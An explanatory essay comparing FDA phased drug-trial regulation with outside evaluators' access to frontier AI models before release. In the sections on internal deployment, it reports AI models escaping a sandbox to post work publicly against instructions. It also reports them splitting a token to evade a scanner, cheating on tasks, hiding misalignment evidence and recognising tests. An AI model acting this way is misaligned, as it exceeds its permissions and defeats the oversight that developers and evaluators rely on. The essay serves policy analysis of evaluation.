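# What phased drug trial regulation teaches about pre-deployment access for AI evaluators

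## How drug trials and outside AI evaluations work

A clinical trial is a study that tests a drug or another treatment in people. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first run a series of these trials and give the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether the drug can be sold. Companies that build advanced AI let outsiders test their models, usually shortly before release, for risks such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or a tendency to deceive the people in charge of them. These outsiders mostly work under voluntary agreements, and the company decides much of what they see. Since 2023, several researchers have asked what AI testing could borrow from drug regulation, which has corrected some of its mistakes over most of a century.

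### Who does what in a drug trial

The sponsor is the company or institution that starts a trial, pays for it and is legally responsible for it. It is usually the drug's manufacturer, though universities and public bodies sponsor trials too. Investigators, rather than the sponsor, normally treat the patients. Most are doctors at hospitals and clinics. The international guideline on good clinical practice defines an investigator as the person responsible for the conduct of a trial at one site, according to ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025).

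Before anyone receives the drug, an ethics committee, called an Institutional Review Board in the United States, reviews the trial plan. The American Kidney Fund's patient guide *Phases of clinical trials* explains that the board makes sure the trial's benefits outweigh its risks and the sponsor takes participants' safety seriously. Some trials also have a data monitoring board, which regulators call a data monitoring committee. This group is independent of the investigators, sees interim results, and can recommend that the sponsor change or stop the trial.

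A drug trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets out who may take part, how many people the trial needs, what dose they get, what the investigators measure and when, and how they will analyse the data. The protocol also specifies whether there is a control group, which gets a dummy pill or the existing treatment so that investigators can compare the results with those of the drug.

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, and the primary endpoint is the one on which the trial's conclusion is based. For a heart drug, the primary endpoint might be the number of deaths within two years. Preregistration means recording the endpoints and analysis plan, with a date, before anyone knows the results. This makes it easier to catch selective reporting, the practice of publishing, omitting or changing results according to how they turned out. A sponsor that measures twenty outcomes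 and publishes only the three that favour its drug is reporting selectively, even if all three numbers are correct.

### From the laboratory to approval

Drug development starts with laboratory and animal studies. If the drug looks promising, the sponsor applies to the FDA for permission to give it to people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application must contain the animal data, manufacturing information, the protocols of the planned studies and anything already known from use in humans. FDA specialists have 30 days to review it and can put the trial on hold if, for example, it would expose participants to unreasonable risk. They rarely do this, and more often send comments meant to improve the trial.

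Trials in people then run through three phases before approval, and a fourth follows once the drug is on the market. The FDA's guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a dose the body tolerates and the acute side effects | About 70% |
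| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and for more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Watch safety in wider use | |

Multiplying the three percentages leaves six or seven drugs out of every hundred that enter phase 1. The phases usually follow one another, though the current federal rule, eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, allows them to overlap.

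Later phases enroll more people because larger groups are more likely to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of a thousand. If 80 people take it in phase 1, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 8%. If 3,000 people take it, the chance is about 95%. Phase 3 therefore supplies most of the safety data, but it can still miss some rarer harms, which is one reason for phase 4. In every phase, investigators record adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences in people given the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. Investigators would record a broken leg as well as liver failure, and consider the cause afterwards.

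A sponsor that is satisfied with its results files a second, much larger application for permission to sell the drug. It includes the trial results, details of the sponsor's factories and quality control, and the proposed label. FDA staff write their own assessment of whether the benefits justify the risks. They can approve the drug outright or attach conditions, such as further trials or limits on distribution, and the sponsor can appeal the decision. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, summarised this step in a 2024 comparison of drug and AI regulation.

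### The disasters behind the US laws

Congress built this system in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely for some time as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic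 Act followed in June 1938. It required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II* of the agency's legal history.

Thalidomide exposed gaps in the 1938 law. A manufacturer did not have to show that its drug worked, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. It also did not have to tell the agency that it was testing a drug on people. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* identifies this last gap as the one Congress could no longer ignore. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the US application, refused to approve it because the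 safety evidence was largely anecdotal. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but the applicant had already given it to some 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took it in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated trial. The FDA's account links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 made manufacturers prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, required the informed consent of participants and stopped treating the FDA's silence after 60 days as permission to sell.

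### From training run to release

The developer is AI's counterpart to the sponsor. It is the company that trains a model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer first trains the model to predict what comes next in very large quantities of text and other data, then trains it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at different points, called checkpoints.

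A developer's staff often use a model before the public can. This internal deployment can range from answering staff questions to writing much of the company's code or helping to train the next model. The product also keeps changing after public release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists longer inputs, specialised retraining and new tools such as web search among the later changes that could justify a fresh test.

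An outside evaluator is an organisation, independent of the developer, that tests a model or examines the developer's safety claims. Four of them come up again and again:

- METR is an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and what risks follow from that.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. It began work in 2023.
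- The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests models for risks to security and public safety.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation sits in the Department of Commerce, within the federal standards agency NIST.

Both government institutes began testing models by agreement with the developers, and had no power like the FDA's to keep a product off the market.

In a typical short test, the developer gives evaluators access to a late checkpoint through an online interface. The evaluators give the model questions and tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, explaining a dangerous laboratory procedure, or working through an invented office scenario in which the model would gain by lying. They score the answers, try to get around the model's refusals, and write up their findings. The developer may then cite those findings in the safety documents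 that accompany the release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys the conditions under which outside evaluators work. They often have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs (sometimes including the model's written reasoning) but not inspect the computations inside. They usually have access for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The survey also found assessments that lasted more than 20 working days, and cases where evaluators had no access before release. Evaluators who have only a few days cannot easily design tests for the particular model, or fix and repeat a test that went wrong. This can lead to a false negative, where a test fails to find a dangerous capability that the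 model has.

AI evaluations also have no agreed equivalent of the trial protocol. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could look harmless in a test and act differently once in use. Krywko describes a related experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The average effect was small, and it is only indirect evidence about how models respond to tests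 because it concerned the user's identity. But newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

Testing a late checkpoint also leaves out whatever happened before it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, for example if a model tampered with its successor's training. On this view evaluators need to be present much earlier, and in September 2026 several developers said they would let them in. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI in the first phase of its programme,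 examining models during training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope.

### What the law compels and what a contract allows

A drug sponsor gives the regulator its data because otherwise it cannot sell the drug. The FDA also has legal powers to obtain trial results and patient data and to inspect a company's processes. Most AI evaluators instead have an access agreement, a contract that sets what they may see, for how long, and what they may publish. It may also allow redaction, which means removing information from the evaluator's report at the developer's request. If a developer declines to show something, the evaluator can negotiate, withdraw or complain publicly, but it generally cannot delay the release.

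The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, compared AI with drugs at length in *Safe before sale* (December 2023). *Safe before sale* draws on interviews with 20 experts and examines how the FDA oversees both drugs and medical devices. It treats the agency's highest-risk class of devices as the closest parallel to large AI models, and recommends requiring developers to satisfy a regulator before release. The AI Now Institute's 2024 study covers the FDA's tools more broadly, including what the agency does after a product is on sale and how its demands generate new information.

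In a podcast interview on 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, proposed that the makers of the most advanced AI should have to prove their products safe before release, as drug companies do. The interview brought the idea to a much wider audience. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had recently attended, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account by the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

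## Moving from one test phase to the next

At the start of phase 1, nobody knows how a drug will affect people, so the sponsor gives it to very few of them. If the drug is dangerous, it harms only those few. This only works if someone reviews the results from one group before the next group starts, and if someone has the power to stop the testing. In the United States, the FDA has that power. Within a trial, the protocol sets smaller steps, sometimes specifying the number of minutes between dosing one volunteer and the next.

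### Permission for the first dose

Before testing a drug in people, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, which works as a limited exemption from the ban on distributing unapproved drugs. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, lets a sponsor with an IND in effect ship the drug for research, but not sell it commercially, test-market it or promote it as safe or effective. The sponsor needs the FDA's written authorisation to charge participants for the drug.

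If the FDA does not respond during its 30-day review, the trial can start, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The agency can also let the trial start sooner or order a clinical hold. Investigators may not give anyone the drug until the IND takes effect. Congress ended a similar arrangement for drug sales in 1962 but kept this one for trials, which expose far fewer people.

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. During a hold on a running trial, no new participants may join and receive the drug, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. The grounds for a hold in phase 1 include unreasonable risk to participants, investigators who lack the right training, and a sponsor that has supplied too little information to judge the risk. From phase 2 onwards, the FDA can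 also impose a hold if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives. This fits the aim of the agency's review, which concentrates on safety in phase 1 and later also covers whether the trial will produce data good enough for a decision on approval.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a trial to stop. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every listed deficiency, the agency has 30 days to review the answer. The trial stays stopped until the FDA tells the sponsor it may resume, even if those 30 days pass without a reply. If nothing else works, the agency can terminate the IND. The sponsor must then end all trials under that IND and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug.

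### Raising the dose

Sponsors usually choose the first human dose by taking the highest dose that did no harm in animals, adjusting it for body size, and dividing the result by at least ten. Investigators then raise the dose step by step. The best-known rule for this, the 3+3 design from cancer trials, depends on counting dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects that the protocol defines in advance as too severe to accept.

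Suppose the planned doses are 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg. Three patients take 10 mg, and the investigators watch them for a set period, often three or four weeks. None has a dose-limiting toxicity, so three new patients take 20 mg. One of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, so the investigators give three more patients the same dose, and none of those three has one. The rule accepts one case in six, so the next three patients take 40 mg. Two of them have dose-limiting toxicities, and escalation stops. The investigators set the maximum tolerated dose at 20 mg, the highest dose with no more than one case in six. Twelve patients have taken the drug, only three of them at the dose that proved too high, and none at 80 mg.

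The rule limits patients' exposure but is not very precise. Let *p* be the true share of patients who would have a dose-limiting toxicity at a given dose. The investigators raise the dose if none of the first three patients has one, or if exactly one does and none of the next three does. The probability of raising the dose is therefore (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

| True share of patients with a severe reaction | Chance that the investigators raise the dose |
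|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Under the 3+3 rule, a dose that seriously harms half of those who take it still has about a one in six chance of passing. Many statisticians prefer designs that use the results from all doses so far to estimate the risk of the next one. But the 3+3 rule has stayed popular, partly because anyone can apply it without a computer and everyone knows beforehand which result will stop the trial.

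### TGN1412

A small group protects people only if the investigators leave enough time between one person's dose and the next. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its sponsor, the small German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo, at intervals of about ten minutes.

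The first symptoms, including severe headaches, began about an hour after the infusions, when all six men in the drug group had already been dosed. All six developed a cytokine storm, a flood of immune signalling proteins that damages the body's own organs, and went into intensive care with multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

The dose had looked very safe. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The usual conversion and the division by ten gave a human starting dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, and TeGenero went lower still, to 0.1, a five-hundredth of what the monkeys had received. Later research suggested that the low dose did not protect the men because the T cells that reacted in them lack the drug's target in the monkey species TeGenero had used. The animal results did not carry over to humans, so the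 investigators could not have relied on any safety factor based on them. If they had treated one man and waited until the next day before treating the others, probably only one man would have been harmed.

The British government asked a group of experts under the pharmacologist Gordon Duff what should change, and in 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued guidance for first trials in humans. The guidance advised investigators to leave an adequate observation period between dosing the first participants. For high-risk drugs, it advised sponsors to work out the starting dose from the smallest amount likely to have a biological effect, rather than only from the largest amount that had left animals unharmed. One reason the FDA now gives for a clinical hold is simultaneous dosing with a product that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

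The new guidance did not prevent a different timing failure. In January 2016 a volunteer in Rennes, France, fell ill after several daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474 and went to hospital. The next morning staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The hospitalized man died a week later. The European agency revised its guidance in 2017, paying more attention to repeated doses and rules for stopping. Both trials had small groups, but information about one person's reaction was not used in time to decide whether to dose the next person.

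### What counts as first exposure to a model

A drug is first given to people on a known date, and before then it threatens few people beyond those who handle it in the laboratory. For AI, the obvious counterpart to that date is public release, and outside evaluators have done most of their testing shortly before it. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is the wrong time to test. Clinical trials and crash tests suit products whose main risk falls on the user, but a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company.

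METR described three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. It could, for example, sabotage research or copy itself to machines outside the company's control, possibly during training. Withdrawing the model does not remove all the risk, because its weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. METR still thought pre-release tests were probably necessary. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use.

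Some models may never be released, and a test scheduled around public release would miss them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, well above the 54.8% and 50.3% of two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried a different schedule, assessing companies at a fixed time whether or not they were about to release anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored those models. METR looked for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the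 means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for looking earlier still, at the training itself. It argues that two conditions have to hold for a test of the final checkpoint to miss a scheming model. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing obviously wrong under effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for evaluators to work out how it would act in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may not yet meet both conditions. For instance, it might write openly about playing along with its training to protect some goal. Later training could stop the model from writing this while leaving the goal in place.

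The developer could cause this without meaning to. Suppose its staff notice alarming reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning. That may be sensible once, but if they do it again and again, they are in effect training the model to look harmless. Apollo therefore proposes three kinds of inspection:

- tests of intermediate checkpoints;
- examination of the training data and the tasks on which the model earned rewards;
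- review of a log showing what the developer saw during training and what it changed in response.

Apollo expects little delay from this, since the work can go on alongside training. But it is "very uncertain" about the premise that scheming is much easier to detect during training, and concedes that a model could start scheming without leaving detectable signs at any stage. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting them. I don't think the proposal proves that final tests fail, but the possibility is serious enough to justify looking at earlier checkpoints, particularly as sharing some of them need not burden the developer much.

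METR (2026) raised a similar concern after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's misbehaviour, including cheating and concealment, fairly easy to see, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a future model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have improved or become better at evading the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

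### OpenAI's paused model

An incident that OpenAI described in July 2026 shows how internal use of a model can expose people outside the company to risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave staff limited, monitored access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

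In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off outside networks. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

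In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that scored its task. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss a plan like this because each step may look acceptable.

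OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

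This roughly resembles a clinical hold, with a stop, a list of problems, a response and a restart, but OpenAI did every part of it. It decided how many people could use the model, when to stop, which failures mattered and whether the repairs were good enough. A small replay of known incidents is also better evidence about those incidents than about new ones. Still, limiting access let OpenAI stop before more people used the model, and its account supports taking small first steps. Even a test can put outsiders at risk, though. That same July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

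### Staged release as a substitute for phases

The nearest thing AI has to trial phases is staged release, in which a developer lets a few people use a model before opening it to more. OpenAI's paused model was at the first stage, when only a limited number of staff could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol went through a later stage. R&D World reported that OpenAI offered it to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026. OpenAI said it would continue testing during this preview while it worked towards broader availability. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists the models Apollo has tested, dates the system card (the developer's main safety document) for the full launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI rated the model's risks the same at the preview and at the full launch: high for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below the high threshold for AI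 self-improvement.

A preview of an AI model can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as a phase 2 drug trial can. But a drug sponsor has to file a protocol for the next trial, and the FDA can stop that trial. An AI developer can make the preview as short as it likes and choose which results would delay the launch. Preview partners may also be customers, whereas the investigational new drug (IND) rules prohibit a sponsor from test-marketing its drug.

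The number of users is also a poor measure of exposure. A drug given to 20 people acts only in those people, but a model used by 20 employees may affect people who have never heard of it if it can reach the internet, as happened to the NanoGPT contestants. Limits on the model's tools, network access and time running unattended are closer to limits on a drug's dose, and may therefore matter more than limits on the number of users.

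UK AISI has suggested tying tests to changes in risk instead of to a single release date. In addition to later product changes that might justify a retest, it proposes testing when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training. It would also retest when outside developments, such as new agent software, let users get more out of an existing model. A developer that followed this plan would not have phases of fixed length, but it would have a reason to pause and test the model before each large increase in its capabilities.

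### Do results carry from one stage to the next?

A phase 3 trial can build on phase 2 because both test the same substance. The FDA can therefore put a trial on hold if the product cannot stay chemically stable throughout the testing programme. Sponsors also test a drug for a particular disease. A company generally needs a new IND to test an already marketed drug for a new official use, or in a way that significantly increases its risks, such as at a higher dose.

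A model has no comparable stability, because the developer can keep training it and adding tools after the test. Even after release, the same product can behave differently from week to week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several ChatGPT models. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. The team cautions that changes to the models' instructions and other adjustments complicate the comparison, but those changes are part of the problem, because someone using the product a month after the test may be using a different system under the same name.

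A general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no single approved use. The contrast is not absolute, because doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a disease that is not on its label, and the IND rules do not cover that. But a doctor still decides whether each patient should get the drug, usually at a dose that has been studied. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot may next run for days with access to a company's files.

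Results can fail to carry over even between two tests of the same property. Apollo Research reported in July 2025 that its simple tests of the abilities needed for scheming were of limited use in predicting how models did in its fuller scheming tests. Similarly, TGN1412 affected men differently from monkeys, although Apollo could discover the mismatch in its tests without hurting anyone. Evaluators should use early results to choose the next test, and should still run that test.

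### When the model recognises the test

Patients can tell that they are in a trial, which is why investigators often hide from them who received the placebo, but the drug itself acts the same way in or out of a trial. Drugs therefore have no equivalent of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Since 2025, evaluators have tried to measure how common it is in models, most of them by counting how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning.

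According to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found in 2025 that GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how someone would grade the task or what behaviour would earn a reward. In 14% it specifically recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model deceived less often in samples where it mentioned such a test, and Apollo at first took this as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it knew it was being watched. Apollo withdrew that claim after a better analysis showed that some test scenarios produced more awareness and others more deception, and that within most individual scenarios the two had no significant relationship.

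Directly changing a model's awareness of being tested gives stronger evidence of its effect on behaviour than looking for a correlation. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. Hobbhahn also reported that awareness had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers.

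By 2026 the problem was affecting what evaluators felt able to conclude. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, Apollo Research found that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, although a fall of that size would be an excellent result in a drug trial. Astra mentioned that it was in a test in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Apollo assessed in October, also misbehaved much less than earlier models. It mentioned tests much more, and when asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

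A fall in these figures would not show that a model had become worse at recognising tests. The AI news site Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so.

Models can also exploit a test. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

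### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method that avoids many of the signs that reveal to a model that it is being tested. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed, and replace the older model's last answer with one written by the new model. An automated language-model grader checks these new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and another automated review looks for new kinds. The researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is in use, they run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

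The conversations look real to a model because everything before the final answer is real. Williams and colleagues compared them with ordinary use and with conventional tests, all involving GPT-5.2. The first column of figures shows how often a separate copy of the model classified the material as a test when asked directly. The other two show how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or discussed how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

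| Material | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Discusses oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The forecasts were useful but uneven. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use, although it had updated its software after the model's release. It made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that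 earlier models had handled badly, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. Across all the forecasts, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate than a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed, the simulation came closer in 8. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and it expects to be able to reduce those differences.

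Simulation also has trouble with rare harms, for the same reason that a phase 1 trial does. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The method also relies on old conversations, which may not contain the situations that a much more capable model will encounter.

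That last limit matters for models like the one OpenAI paused. Its failures came from persistence over long tasks, and the main ChatGPT study simulated only one answer at a time. The team did try a harder version, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. Letting an untested model act on live systems could have caused the harm the researchers were trying to predict, so another model imitated the responses of files, programs and websites. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a model trying to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce. This is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming their results would hold after a sudden jump in what models can do.

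Outside evaluators don't have the developer's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, though that difference was not statistically significant.

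## Fixing the outcome measures before the test

OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before it looked at real use, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards to seem more accurate. Drug sponsors do something similar when they preregister a trial. AI evaluators seldom preregister their tests, so outsiders often can't tell whether they chose a measure before or after seeing how the model did on it.

The choice of outcome measures can determine a test's conclusion. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A developer with dozens of evaluations may well find a few on which its new model looks better.

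### Registering a trial

Suppose a sponsor wants to test a heart drug on 2,000 patients. Before enrolling anyone, it enters the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Institutes of Health runs. The entry lists the trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility rules, and primary and secondary outcome measures.

The primary endpoint has to be specific. "Better heart health" would let the sponsor pick from blood pressure, chest pain, hospital admissions and deaths, whereas "death from any cause within 24 months of the first dose" leaves it very little choice. Secondary endpoints cover other outcomes, such as hospital admissions. If the drug is not shown to reduce deaths but seems to reduce admissions, the sponsor can report that, but readers will know it was not the main question and will usually want another trial to confirm it.

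A registry entry is short, so the sponsor's statisticians also write a statistical analysis plan. In it, they choose the statistical test, list the subgroups they will examine separately, and decide how to handle missing data. They should finish it before anyone can see which patients received the drug. Even with a fixed endpoint, these decisions can change the result. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo. The investigators count 80 deaths in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group, but they have lost track of 30 patients who stopped taking the drug. If the statisticians count those 30 as alive, 8% of the drug group died, against 10% of the placebo group. If they count them as dead, 11% of the drug group died, and the drug looks worse than the placebo.

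Sponsors sometimes change their plans for good reasons, such as slow enrollment. They then file a dated amendment, and the registry keeps the earlier version. Registration therefore makes departures from the plan visible, though it does not prevent them. Anyone can compare the date of the change with the date when the sponsor could first have seen results. Shortening the follow-up from 24 months to 18 is suspicious in the last month of a trial but not in the first.

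### Why the number of endpoints matters

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. If a trial of a drug with no effect tests *k* independent endpoints, each with a false positive rate of *a*, the chance that none gives a false positive is (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. For 20 endpoints and a rate of 0.05, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

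| Independent endpoints tested | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

On average, half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful. A sponsor looking only for apparent benefits has a 2.5% chance of a false positive on each endpoint, which still gives a 40% chance of at least one across 20 endpoints. Real endpoints also tend to overlap, since patients who have fewer heart attacks also spend less time in hospital. This overlap lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but not back to 5% unless all the endpoints measure the same thing.

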